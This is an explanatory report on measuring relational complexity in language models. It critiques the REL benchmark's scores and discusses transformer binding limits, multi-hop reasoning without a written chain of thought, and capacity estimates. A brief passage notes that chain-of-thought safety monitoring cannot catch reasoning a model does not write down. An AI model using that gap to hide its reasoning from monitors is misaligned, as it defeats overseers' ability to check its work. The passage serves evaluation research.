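On C2, a model gets half a mark if its answer is part of the correct piece and the other half if the correct piece is part of its answer. A single carbon atom is part of almost any correct piece, so a model that always gave this answer would score about 50%. The three models that the developers tested scored lower, between 36% and 40%.

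In C3, the model sees some of the molecules that share a formula and has to supply the missing ones, 29 on average. For each of the 1,000 questions, the generator uses a program to list every possible structure for a formula, then shows the model a random selection and keeps the rest as the answer. A question's RC in REL depends on how many structures exist and how many the model has seen. The main score is the share of missing molecules that the model finds, so wrong extra answers don't lower it.

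### Checking the scores against the 1998 rule

REL scores a sum over a row of *n* numbers at *n*. Under the 1998 rule it would score three, however long the row, because a person can add the numbers one at a time and each addition is ternary. REL uses this reasoning for C1, which it scores at two for any number of molecules because the solver only has to remember the shared formula and compare it with the next molecule's formula. The same reasoning should apply to the sum, since a solver can also go through the numbers one at a time.

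The other tasks with high scores can be segmented too. In A3, a solver can take each number from the first row and look for it in the last row until one is missing. In B1, once the solver has found the motif, it can check the sequences one by one. The tree requires few comparisons between pairs of taxa, because the generator only requires the sharing taxa to be at least three branches apart. This rule excludes only pairs with the same immediate parent.

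*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* argues that C3 can't be reduced to a series of two-way comparisons, because the solver has to consider the formula, the whole family of molecules and the ones already shown. However, a solver could propose one structure at a time, check its formula and look for it in the list of molecules already shown. This would be slow and require a lot of chemistry knowledge, but no step would involve the whole family.

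REL also has a supplementary task, C4, in which the model must choose a piece from each molecule so that the pieces together contain a given number of, say, alcohol groups. REL scores the task's relational complexity as the number of molecules, which assumes that the task can't be divided into smaller steps. But the generator finds possible totals by dynamic programming, which can process the molecules one at a time and store only the totals reachable so far, so the task can be divided.

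REL's score of two for C2 may be too low. It assumes that a solver can keep only the largest piece found so far and update it with each molecule, which doesn't always work. For example, the longest run of letters that STONECAT and CATSTONE share is STONE. If the third word is CATNIP, a solver who kept only STONE is left with a single letter and misses CAT, which is in all three words. The solver therefore has to remember every shared piece, not just the largest.

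The scores also include the outcome for some tasks but not others. A row sum in a 3 × 3 grid scores three because its two numbers and their total are all counted, while A5 scores four because its four numbers are counted without their total. The score therefore rises by only one when the count of numbers to be added rises from two to four.

### The case for REL's scores

There are practical grounds for REL's definition. In its algebra tasks, the missing number is a function of other numbers, and the difficulty is set by how many other numbers it depends on. Anyone can count these without a theory of how the solver works, which avoids much of the disagreement between psychologists over scoring. In John (2026), *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, Fesser says that researchers normally need huge inputs to make models fail, whereas these tasks cause failures on small ones.

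They also tested segmentation directly. For some new B1 questions, they instructed the model to look for shared motifs in blocks of ten columns, keep the groups of taxa that recurred, check their distances on the tree and then answer. This raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four sharing taxa, but accuracy stayed at 5% with 25. The developers conclude that the model still has to keep information about many taxa together for its answer to be consistent.

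The result shows that these instructions were not enough. The task may still have easy steps, because the first instruction asks the model to do a large job, comparing all the sequences in every block. A better test would give the model the motif and ask about one taxon at a time. If it answered correctly but still failed to produce the full list, the developers' explanation would be much more convincing.

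In most of its tasks, REL varies the number of values the answer depends on. That number may well be a useful predictor of difficulty, but it isn't relational complexity in the 1998 sense, so a model's result on it can't be compared with the human limit of about four.

### Which tasks resist segmentation?

The best candidate is a supplementary biology task, B2, which asks how mutations in a protein affect one another. The model sees the protein's fitness, a measure of its performance, for every combination of mutations. In one example with two mutations, fitness is 2.40 with neither, 1.75 with the first, 1.25 with the second and 0.57 with both. If the effects added up, fitness with both would be 1.75 + 1.25 − 2.40 = 0.60, only 0.03 above the measured value. REL counts an interaction only if it exceeds 12% of the range in the table, here 0.22, so the correct answer is that the mutations act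 independently. The example prompt doesn't include this threshold, and another answer option is that the double mutant's fitness is lower than predicted, which is also true.

With three mutations, the task includes the kind of three-way interaction that Halford and his co-authors presented in bar graphs in 2005. If *f*₁₁₀ is the fitness with the first two mutations but not the third, and so on, the interaction is

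*f*₁₁₁ − *f*₁₁₀ − *f*₁₀₁ − *f*₀₁₁ + *f*₁₀₀ + *f*₀₁₀ + *f*₀₀₁ − *f*₀₀₀.

This measures how much the interaction between two of the mutations changes when the third is present.

B2 has weaknesses as a scale, though. The table doubles with each added mutation, from four rows for two mutations to 64 for six, and the number of options rises from three to four after the first level. With five or more mutations, the answer describes the strongest pair, the strongest trio that contains it, and whether the other mutations matter. The solver has more combinations to search, but the interactions it has to identify don't keep getting more complex.

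An evaluator could vary relational complexity without changing the amount of text by giving every item a table of the same size. For example, the table could list the brightness of a lamp at all 16 settings of its four switches. An easy question might be whether switch A adds more brightness when B is on. A harder one would be whether the difference that B makes to A's effect is larger when C is on, and the hardest would also involve D. The possible answers would always be yes and no.

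A solver with the right method and somewhere to write down intermediate results can segment any item, including these. Anyone who knows the formula can add its eight terms to a running total, and a computer can answer any of these questions with circuits that combine two signals at a time. The people in the 2005 experiment found the interactions hard because they had to interpret them without such a method.

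### Finding the rule and applying it

The example prompts for REL's algebra tasks don't state the rule, so the model has to discover it first. In A4, each number in a row except the last can have a plus or minus sign, so an *n* × *n* grid has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sign patterns: four for a 3 × 3 grid, 256 for a 9 × 9 grid and more than 500 million for a 30 × 30 grid. A solver can find the signs with algebra instead of trying every pattern, but the largest grid requires solving 29 simultaneous equations. Raising *n* therefore makes the rule harder to find as well as increasing REL's RC.

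A5 keeps the number of variables fixed, but the solver still has to work out the rule. In one example, the first grid has the rows 3 6 5, 4 8 9 and 1 7 9, and the missing number is in the bottom right corner of the second grid. The rule is to find the same position in the first grid, add up its column, then add the number to its left. This gives 5 + 9 + 9 + 7 = 30. The additions are easy, but there are 126 ways to choose four positions out of nine. The published A6 example uses five positions and also works modulo 11, meaning that each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The A5 example doesn't use a modulus, so the two differ in more than the number of variables.

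A7 is the clearest case. The paper gives it a relational complexity of six, but the generator in the paper's appendix adds only four neighbours, all in the same grid. The grid below follows the generator's rule.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | ? |

The edges wrap around, so in a 3 × 3 grid a cell's neighbours are the other two cells in its row and the other two in its column. Here their values are 4, 0, 5 and 6, which sum to 15, and dividing 15 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

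There is also a much simpler way to get the answer. Let *a* be the number in a cell, and *r* and *c* the totals of its row and column. The four neighbours add up to *r* + *c* − 2*a*, so the rule requires 3*a* = *r* + *c*, modulo 7. Adding this equation over all nine cells gives 3*T* = 6*T*, where *T* is the total of the grid, so *T* must be 0 modulo 7. Adding it over a diagonal, which has one cell in each row and column, gives 3*D* = 2*T*, where *D* is the diagonal's total, so *D* must also be 0 modulo 7. In the example, 1 + 5 + ? must be a multiple of 7, so the missing number is 1.

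In a 3 × 3 grid, two numbers are enough to determine the third, so the effective complexity is ternary. Even so, all three models scored near chance. The difficulty of discovering a rule that involves remainders and wraps around the edges explains this better than high arity does.

The developers' notes on A3 also support this. Claude sometimes went back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on one, it was usually right and could almost always work out the missing number. Accuracy on A5 and A6 also improved with larger inputs, perhaps because the extra numbers helped the models identify the rule.

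An evaluator can separate the two sources of difficulty by writing each item in two versions, one that states the rule and one that doesn't. Discovering a rule needs its own score, even though it is a valuable ability and may itself require considering many things together, as in the puzzle about days of the week.

### A checklist for a cleaner set of items

1. Apply the same scoring rule to every task, with the same assumption about whether the solver can take notes. Always count the outcome as a variable, or never do.
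2. Run the reduction test by computer on the finished items, and search for shortcuts like the diagonals in A7.
3. Use one template for all levels of RC. Fill the simpler items with irrelevant variables so that they have the same length and the same number of entities.
4. Vary the number of steps and the operand complexity separately from RC, and include some items that are longer without being more complex.
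5. Use familiar relations between unfamiliar things, and check that the model can read each value correctly by itself.
6. Ask for one short answer from the same number of options at every level. Include wrong options that a solver would choose if it ignored one of the variables.
7. State the rule in half the items and leave it out of their matched partners.
8. Before testing any model, work out the score for guessing at random and for giving the same answer every time.

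## Choosing whether to test the bare network, the reasoning model or the model with tools

An evaluator can give the same test item to a language model in three ways. The model can answer immediately, so that all the work happens inside the network. It can write out a chain of thought first, or do that and also use tools, such as a programming language or chemistry software. Writing and tools both let the model segment the task, so the three tests measure different things.

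The earlier lamp question asks whether the difference switch B makes to switch A's effect is larger when switch C is on. The relation is quaternary because it links three switches and a brightness. A model that answers immediately has to work out the yes or no answer from the table without notes. A model that can write notes can keep a running total, which makes each step ternary. A model that can run code can calculate the sum with one line and then only has to compare the result with zero.

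Halford and colleagues score a task by the least demanding strategy available, so letting a solver take notes or run programs can lower the task's relational complexity. To use one set of labels for all three tests, an evaluator should label each item by the relation in it, which the reduction test can classify, rather than by the steps a particular solver takes.

Even a model that writes nothing can segment a task into steps to some extent, because a network has many layers and each works on the results of the one before. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this depth, which is the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written word. Two models that both answer immediately may differ in opaque serial depth, and the deeper one can fit in more steps.

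### The cost of binding in the 1998 model

Halford and colleagues built a neural network model that represents each item, including the relation itself, as a list of *n* numbers. To store "John loves Mary", the network multiplies every number in the list for "loves" by every number in the list for "John" and every number in the list for "Mary". Each product needs its own binding unit, so a binary relation takes *n*³ units, and each further argument multiplies the total by *n*. With *n* = 16, a binary relation takes 4,096 units, a ternary relation takes 65,536 and a quaternary relation takes 1,048,576.

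| Arity | Binding units |
|---|---|
| Unary | 256 |
| Binary | 4,096 |
| Ternary | 65,536 |
| Quaternary | 1,048,576 |
| Five arguments | 16,777,216 |

The network needs many units but little time. If all the units work at once, it can find the missing part of a quaternary fact in about seven steps. Storing another fact, such as "Tom loves Wendy", takes no extra units because the network adds the new products to the ones already there.

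In simulations, the limit was soft. Halford and colleagues took a network for quaternary relations with *n* = 16 and deleted 93.75% of its binding units, leaving 65,536, the number a ternary relation normally uses. The network still reliably distinguished stored facts from false ones. How much damage a network could tolerate depended on how many facts it stored per unit.

A network can also bind with fewer units by pairing each item with its role (John with "lover", Mary with "loved"). A quaternary fact then takes 4 × 16 = 64 units. But each fact needs its own group of units, because otherwise there would be no way to tell who loves whom. Halford and colleagues object that networks of this kind lack some properties of human relational knowledge and need many units to store many facts. However, a puzzle with a dozen facts would take fewer than a thousand units, so the steep growth in the table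 depends on the binding method.

A language model can't be using the full 1998 method with its own much longer lists of numbers. With 4,096 numbers per item, a ternary relation would take 281 trillion binding units, about 700 times the number of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model. If language models bind variables, they do it with fewer units.

### Pairs and triples in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which represent each input token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head turns every token's list into a query and a key, and multiplies each query by each key to score that pair of tokens. It then gives each token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with the most weight on those that scored highest. Another part of the layer processes each token separately, so tokens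 interact only through comparisons of pairs.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, worked out what this means for two tasks. In both, the network receives a list of *N* numbers and must output yes or no for each one. In the pair task, the correct output is yes if adding a number from the list gives a multiple of a fixed number *M*. In the triple task, it is yes if adding two numbers from the list does. If *M* is 10 and the list is 1, 3, 6, 9, the answer in the pair task is yes for 1 and 9, because 1 + 9 = 10. In the triple task, it is yes for 1, 3 and 6, because 1 + 3 + 6 = 10.

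A single attention head can do the pair task with queries and keys of only three numbers, however long the list is. It represents each number in the list as an angle, with *M* as a full turn. Two numbers add up to a multiple of *M* exactly when their angles, *a* and *b*, add up to a whole number of turns, which is when cos(*a* + *b*) is at its maximum. Since cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, the head can compute it as a dot product using two numbers from each token, and a dot product is how it already scores pairs. The third number lets the head attend to a blank token when nothing matches.

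For the triple task, Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer fails on long lists if

*m* × *p* × *H* ≤ *cN* / log log *N*,

where *m* is the length of the queries and keys, *p* is the number of bits of precision, *H* is the number of heads and *c* is a constant. The layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the list. The proof uses a known result about two people who each hold a set and want to know whether the sets overlap. There is a minimum number of bits they must exchange to find out, and a small layer that could detect triples would let them do it with fewer.

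The theorem covers only one layer, while large language models have dozens. It applies only to a layer that is right on every possible list, so a layer that is usually right doesn't contradict it. Nobody can use it to calculate where a particular model will fail, because it doesn't give the value of *c*. The original proof assumed limited precision, but *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit without that assumption.

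Sanford and colleagues conjectured that adding layers wouldn't help much, because the depth or some other measure of the network's size would still have to grow as a power of *N*. In March 2026, *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* still described a limit of this kind as a conjecture.

Layers do help when the triples have structure. If two of the three numbers must be next to each other, two layers are enough. The first adds each number to its neighbour, and the second checks whether any number matches one of these sums. This is conceptual chunking, because the second layer receives only the sum. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language mostly has this kind of structure. A model can link a subject, verb and object because the words are usually close together, or because it can link two of them and then add the third.

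Attention can also score three tokens at a time. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) includes a proof that an attention head of this kind can detect triples with only seven numbers per token, using the cosine of three angles instead of two. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which attention that scores *t* tokens at a time can detect matches among *t* tokens. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of items compared, since a list of 1,000 tokens has a million ordered pairs but a billion ordered triples. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports that when small models were trained on a triple task, standard attention kept lagging behind two methods with three-way computation, even with more layers and more training data.

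The triple task is hard because the input doesn't indicate which numbers belong together, and each number has about *N*²/2 pairs it could go with, so these results don't show that transformers have trouble with ternary relations as such. Sanford and colleagues also studied a task in which the input specifies which *q* tokens to combine. One attention head can do this if the length of its queries and keys grows roughly in proportion to *q*. Bringing together four marked items should therefore require queries and keys about twice as long as bringing together two, whereas in the 1998 model with *n* = 16 a quaternary relation requires 256 times the resources of a binary one. This comparison leaves out the work of computing an answer from the items once they are together, because the theory puts no limit on the functions the rest of the layer can compute.

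An item that names its variables is therefore a different test from one where the model must find them in a long list, even if both have the same RC. The theory gives a reason to expect difficulty only when the model must find the variables.

### Signs of binding inside models

*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* reports a search for binding in three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The prompts contained relations with three to six arguments. A token's internal state is a point in space, and an ordered group of points has an orientation, just as a hand is either left or right. If a model represents a four-argument relation as a whole, groups of four tokens from the same relation should share an orientation more often than scrambled groups do, and the effect should be stronger for groups of four than for smaller ones.

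The effect was strongest at the expected size in all 12 combinations of model and arity, and it didn't disappear above four arguments. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the smallest model scored 0.59 for four arguments and 0.95 for six, while the largest scored 0.23 and 0.38. This is evidence that models can represent relations beyond the human limit. However, the effect can't be used to estimate a model's capacity, because it was generally weaker in the largest model than in the smallest. The regular word order of the prompts may also explain some of the effect. In addition, a model can represent a relation without being able to reason with it.

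Another experiment tested whether the model uses such an arrangement. It used pairs of prompts with the same grid but different yes and no entries, and therefore different answers. The researcher changed the internal states for the entries in one prompt to resemble those in the other. Copying their arrangement relative to one another made the model give the other prompt's answer, but shifting them all together or adding noise of the same size had almost no effect. The arrangement therefore affects the answer, but each entry in a grid concerns only one row and one column, so the experiment doesn't show that models use relations with five or six arguments.

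*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traced relational reasoning to particular attention heads in Vicuna-33B. The model used some of the same heads for different tasks, and interfering with them significantly affected its performance.

### Combining facts without writing

A more direct way to test the bare network is to ask questions that require several facts and have the model answer without writing anything first. Researchers call "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" a two-hop question, because the model has to recall one fact and then use it to recall another. Adding hops increases the number of steps but not the peak RC, because each hop is a binary step.

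*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Success therefore depends on how well a model has learned the facts as well as how many it must combine.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, reports how well models answer multi-hop questions about real facts without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while GPT-4 answered 10% and 4%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Gemini got these scores when each question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, and without them it scored 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network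 more tokens to compute with. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much filler to allow, even when the model writes no reasoning.

The same post includes questions that require the model to recall several facts and add them, which is closer to RC because the answer depends on all of them together. With two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. Their scores fell to 7% and 36% when the question asked for the element with that sum as its atomic number, so the extra step lowered accuracy far more than having to combine two facts did.

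Much of the difficulty also came from recalling the facts. When the prompt included a table for each hop and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The difficulty of recalling facts is operand complexity, and an evaluator who wants to measure relational complexity can remove most of it by putting the facts in the prompt.

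Newer models can reason through more hops. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post from September 2026, puts GPT-6 Astra at roughly four or five hops and GPT-5.6 Sol at two or three. To answer one question, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. The test was small, with 24 questions and at least 20 attempts at each.

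Astra is a looped transformer, so it passes data through the same layers more than once. The post suggests that this may give it several chances to look up facts. If so, Astra's advantage may come from fitting more steps inside the network rather than from binding more variables at each step. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need items like the one about the lamp, with the same number of steps at each level of RC.

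The bare network has also improved more slowly than the model that can reason in writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares time horizons without a chain of thought to published horizons with one, which were measured on different tasks. The horizons without a chain of thought took about twice as long to double. Redwood's explanation is that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

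### REL's trials with more tokens, an example and a toolkit

If high RC is hard only because models run out of room to segment, giving them more room should help. The paper on REL, the Harvard benchmark, tested this by letting models use up to 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens on two algebra tasks. In A4, some numbers in a row have a minus sign before they are added up. In A5, each number is the sum of four earlier ones.

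| Token limit | GPT on A4 | Claude on A4 | GPT on A5 | Claude on A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 61.6% |
| 8,192 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| 16,384 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 68.0% | 64.8% |

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* describes the gains as small but consistent. There were 125 questions of each kind, so the gain from the lowest limit to the highest was two to four questions per column. On the chemistry tasks, the limits changed the average score by only 0.4%.

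These limits are too low to settle the matter. The A4 questions used 9 × 9 grids, which have 256 possible patterns of signs. If it takes about 50 tokens to try a pattern on one row, trying them all takes 12,800 tokens. The lowest limit would stop this search less than a third of the way through, and the highest would leave little room for considering any other kind of rule. For a 30 × 30 grid, solving the equations by the standard method takes about 8,000 multiplications, which wouldn't fit within any of the three limits. Claude often ran out of tokens on A3, which also suggests that the limits are too low.

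The models scored only a few points above the guessing rate of 12.5% on A4, even at the token limit that left room for a full search. They may not have searched systematically. Testers would learn more by raising the limit until the scores stop changing and recording how many tokens the models use, because a higher limit makes no difference to a model that stops early.

Repeated attempts helped only a little. GPT-5.2 tried each of 60 biology questions five times, and the developers counted its best answer. With four taxa to find, its score rose from 47% to 60%. Its score didn't change with 10 or 20 taxa, and with 25 it got one question right instead of none. Each level had only 15 questions. Separate attempts also don't segment a task, since each starts from the beginning.

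The developers also put one worked example in the prompt for a tenth of the chemistry questions. On questions with fewer than 20 molecules, scores rose by 6.6 percentage points for C1 (whether the molecules have the same formula), 3.4 for C2 (the largest piece they share) and 6.0 for C3 (which molecules are missing from a set). The order of difficulty stayed the same. This trial provides little evidence about segmentation, because an example can clarify the question but doesn't give the model anywhere to store intermediate results.

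The trial with tools looks like the strongest evidence against the idea that segmentation helps, but it compares different models. On C3, three models without tools found an average of 26% of the missing molecules, while GPT-5.4 with RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, found only 9.4%. The developers report no C3 result for GPT-5.4 without RDKit. Averaging their detailed results over all 1,000 questions gives the following:

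| System | Share of missing molecules found | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 with RDKit | 9% | 50% |

GPT-5.2, the nearest comparison, found only 13% of the missing molecules. GPT-5.4 with RDKit found slightly fewer, but about half of its answers were correct, compared with a quarter of GPT-5.2's. It may have used RDKit to discard wrong answers and then stopped before finding many right ones. Both models scored about 14% on a measure that combines these two results. The results don't suggest that tools made GPT-5.4 worse, but measuring how much they helped would require a C3 run of GPT-5.4 without them.

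RDKit can read a molecule and check its formula, but it also has no command for the hardest part of the task, which is listing every possible structure for a formula. The developers used a program called Surge to do that when they made the questions. A model with Surge could list all the structures and remove the ones in the prompt, and no step would involve more than a molecule and a list. A score with tools therefore depends on which tools the evaluator provides.

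### How far segmentation reaches

Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) discusses an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A typical rule is that if P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true. Applying this rule links three statements, so the step is ternary, and it stays ternary however long or difficult the whole proof is, because checking a proof means repeating simple steps like this one.

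Finding a proof is harder to score, because someone or something has to decide which steps to take. Halford and colleagues argue that people can't invent a step-by-step method for a task unless they can represent its structure, and that someone else has to teach them the method if the structure is too complex for them. According to Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, the AI proof uses a completely new construction. A construction has to meet several requirements at once, and a change that satisfies one may break another. The plan may therefore bind many more variables than any line of the finished proof.

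A planner can reduce the load, for example by chunking, which cuts the hardest Tower of London plans from six slots to four. Mathematicians do something similar with lemmas, smaller results that they prove separately and then use without thinking about their proofs. A model can also try many plans and discard the ones that fail, which replaces some of the planning with search.

The 2026 proofs show that a limit on how much a network can bind at once needn't prevent it from solving extremely hard problems when it can write and check its work. They don't show how many variables the hardest planning step involved, because that depends on how the model arrived at the plan, which the finished proofs don't record.

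Where the model plans also matters. A plan made before the model writes anything has to fit within the capacity of the bare network, but a model that works out its plan in writing can segment the plan as well. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the view that models plan their later reasoning internally with the view that the written steps remain critical.

### Which system suits which purpose

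The bare network is the best choice for studying how a transformer binds variables, because fewer steps come between the relation and the answer. Testing it also matters for safety monitoring that relies on a model's chain of thought, since such monitoring can't catch reasoning the model doesn't write down. The evaluator should put all the necessary facts in the prompt, fix the amount of filler, and mark an answer wrong if the model wrote any reasoning first. The AI company's records of reasoning tokens can help check whether it did, as they did in the Astra test.

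It is less clear which system to compare with people. The participants in the 2005 experiment on interactions had no ready-made method, but they could look back at the graph and silently talk themselves through it. The bare network can't do this, while a model with thousands of reasoning tokens can keep far more notes than a person can hold in memory. A short chain of thought may be the closest match, and an evaluator who claims that a model is above or below the human limit should report results for several chain-of-thought lengths.

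To forecast what a model will do in practice, it makes sense to test the system people will use, with the same token limit and tools. A chemist who has both RDKit and Surge will learn little from the score of a model that has only one of them. The result will apply to the tested combination of model and tools, so the evaluator will need to repeat the test when either changes.

Running the same items on all three systems is more informative than testing only one. If the bare network starts to fail at four variables and the reasoning model only at eight, writing out its reasoning lets the model split the relation up. If both fail at four, the reasoning model may not know how to split the relation, or the steps may still be too hard. The evaluator can then write out the steps and give them to the model one at a time. If the model gets each step right, it lacked a plan for splitting the relation.

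## Reading a capacity from the scores

An evaluator can test a model at several levels of relational complexity and take the level at which it starts to fail as the model's capacity. Whether this is a valid measure depends on why the scores fall. REL, the benchmark from Harvard and the Broad Institute, has enough published results to examine the cause.

### REL's results for three models

Fesser and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on REL. The table gives average accuracy on the algebra tasks over all grid sizes, as reported on their project page. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

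| Task | REL's RC | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (identical numbers) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A2 (fixed step) | 2 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| A3 (same numbers, new order) | 3 to 30 | 54.2% | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| A4 (sum with signs) | 3 to 30 | 16.8% | 23.6% | 28.0% |
| A5 (sum of four numbers) | 4 | 74.2% | 71.6% | 79.2% |
| A6 (sum of five numbers) | 5 | 54.2% | 50.8% | 59.4% |
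| A7 (sum of neighbours) | 6 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 10.6% |

Input size alone can't explain this pattern. Accuracy on A2 was still about 91% on 30 × 30 grids, where Claude and Gemini had fallen to the guessing rate on A3. Two weaker models with public weights show the same contrast. From the smallest grid to the largest, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 91% to 82% on A2 but from 65% to 14% on A3. Qwen3-4B fell from 62% to 50% on A2 and from 55% to 10% on A3.

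On A5 and A6, where REL's RC doesn't depend on the size of the input, the three models scored higher with larger inputs. On A5, their scores rose from 56–64% with the smallest inputs to 77–87% with the largest. On A6, they rose from 41–50% to 53–64%.

In the tree task, B1, a model must list every taxon that shares a copied stretch of DNA. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such taxa to 1% with 25. The developers fitted a regression for each model to measure how much of the variation in accuracy each question feature explained on its own. RC, the number of taxa sharing the stretch, accounted for the largest share of the explainable variance.

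| Model | Share for RC | Next strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | Motif length relative to the sequence, 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | Prompt length, 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | Distance between taxa on the tree, 6% |

These are shares of the variation the regression explained, which may be much less than the total. Motif length also had a large effect. The models averaged about 1% when the motif took up less than 5% of the sequence and 25% when it took up 25–30%, a range of 24 percentage points, compared with 34 for RC. The developers class this effect as operand complexity, because a short motif is harder to find in a long sequence.

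Some of the paper's summary figures need correcting, though the scores still fall in each case. The *Falsification logbook*, an entry in a 2026 reproducibility challenge, recalculated the figures from the paper's tables and charts. The paper reports a 45% drop in algebra between RC 3 and RC 9, but the logbook calculates 35%. The paper also reports a 39.7% drop between the first and third chemistry tasks, but the drop is 39.7 percentage points, or 60% of the starting score.

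All three models date from late 2025. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* tests only one later model, GPT-5.4, and only on two chemistry tasks, C3 and C4. The results therefore don't show where the best current models would begin to fail.

### Calculating a capacity estimate

Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so the first step is to remove them. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a success rate of *g*. Its score is then *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which rearranges to

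*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

With eight options, the guessing rate *g* is 12.5%, so a model that solves half the items and guesses on the rest will score 56.25% on average. The capacity estimate is the relational complexity (RC) at which *k*, the share of items solved without guessing, drops to 50%. It usually lies between two tested levels, and the simplest way to find it is to draw a straight line between their scores and read off the RC where the line crosses 56.25%.

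REL doesn't include such an estimate. The new calculation below applies this method to REL's scores, using the midpoint of the range for the three models.

| Inputs | A5 (RC 4), corrected | A6 (RC 5), corrected | A7 (RC 6), corrected | Capacity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 54% | 38% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Largest | 79% | 53% | 0% | 5.0 |

For the smallest inputs, the corrected score crosses 50% about a quarter of the way from RC 4 to RC 5, at 4 + (54.3 − 50) / (54.3 − 37.7) = 4.3. For the largest, it crosses just above RC 5. Each model's average score over all sizes crosses 50% at RC 4.7 for Gemini, 4.9 for Claude and 5.1 for GPT.

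These numbers are close to the human limit of about four only by coincidence. By the 1998 rule, A5 and A6 would both score three once the solver knows which numbers to add.

The estimate also rises by 0.7 from small to large inputs, although the models and the relational complexity of each rule stay the same. A limit on binding alone wouldn't produce this change. If larger inputs help by making the rule easier to discover, the estimate partly measures skill at finding rules.

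The upper estimate also depends on A7, which REL scores too high. Without A7, the large-input scores show only that the estimate is above five. Sampling error adds uncertainty. Each model answered 125 questions per rule and size, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about four percentage points, enough to move one model's small-input estimate by 0.3.

Choosing other algebra tasks changes the result far more. With five-digit numbers in both tasks, GPT scored 91% and Claude 75% on A3 in a 9 × 9 grid, which puts both models' capacity above nine on REL's scale. On A4 in a 3 × 3 grid, they scored 25% and 21%, which puts their capacity below three. A3 only requires a model to notice which number is missing from a row, whereas A4 requires it to work out which numbers to subtract.

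B2, the task about interacting mutations, gives yet another reading of capacity. Of the REL tasks, it is the hardest to segment, so its results should be the most relevant to binding. The table averages GPT-5.2's scores over the available sets of protein data.

| Mutations (REL's RC) | GPT-5.2 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 6 | 9% | 25% |

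Interpolating between the first two rows gives a capacity of 2.3, less than half of GPT's estimate in algebra. But the score rises at four mutations, which wouldn't happen if the model simply had a limit between two and three. With five and six mutations, the score falls well below the guessing rate, so the model must have favored particular wrong answers. The correction for guessing doesn't apply there, because it assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random. The wording of the options may be partly responsible, since a wrong option in this task can also be a true description of the data.

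### Accumulating errors on the tree task

The tree task has no capacity estimate because the average score never reaches 50%. The steep fall in scores may reflect a limit on how many taxa a model can consider together, but it may also reflect accumulated errors on single taxa, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises each one 90% of the time.

Suppose a model identifies each taxon independently and never adds a wrong one. If it scores 35% with four taxa, its success rate per taxon is about 77%, because 0.77⁴ is about 0.35. With 25 taxa, the same success rate predicts a score of 0.77²⁵, or about 0.1%. The models averaged 0.9%, so accumulating errors could explain the whole fall without any limit on binding.

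The next table compares the average scores with two versions of this explanation. One assumes 77% per taxon throughout. The other starts from the score with five taxa and multiplies it by 0.83 for each additional taxon, a factor chosen to match the score with 25 taxa.

| Sharing taxa | Average score | 77% for each taxon | Constant loss after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 59% | – |
| 3 | 30.2% | 45% | – |
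| 4 | 34.9% | 35% | – |
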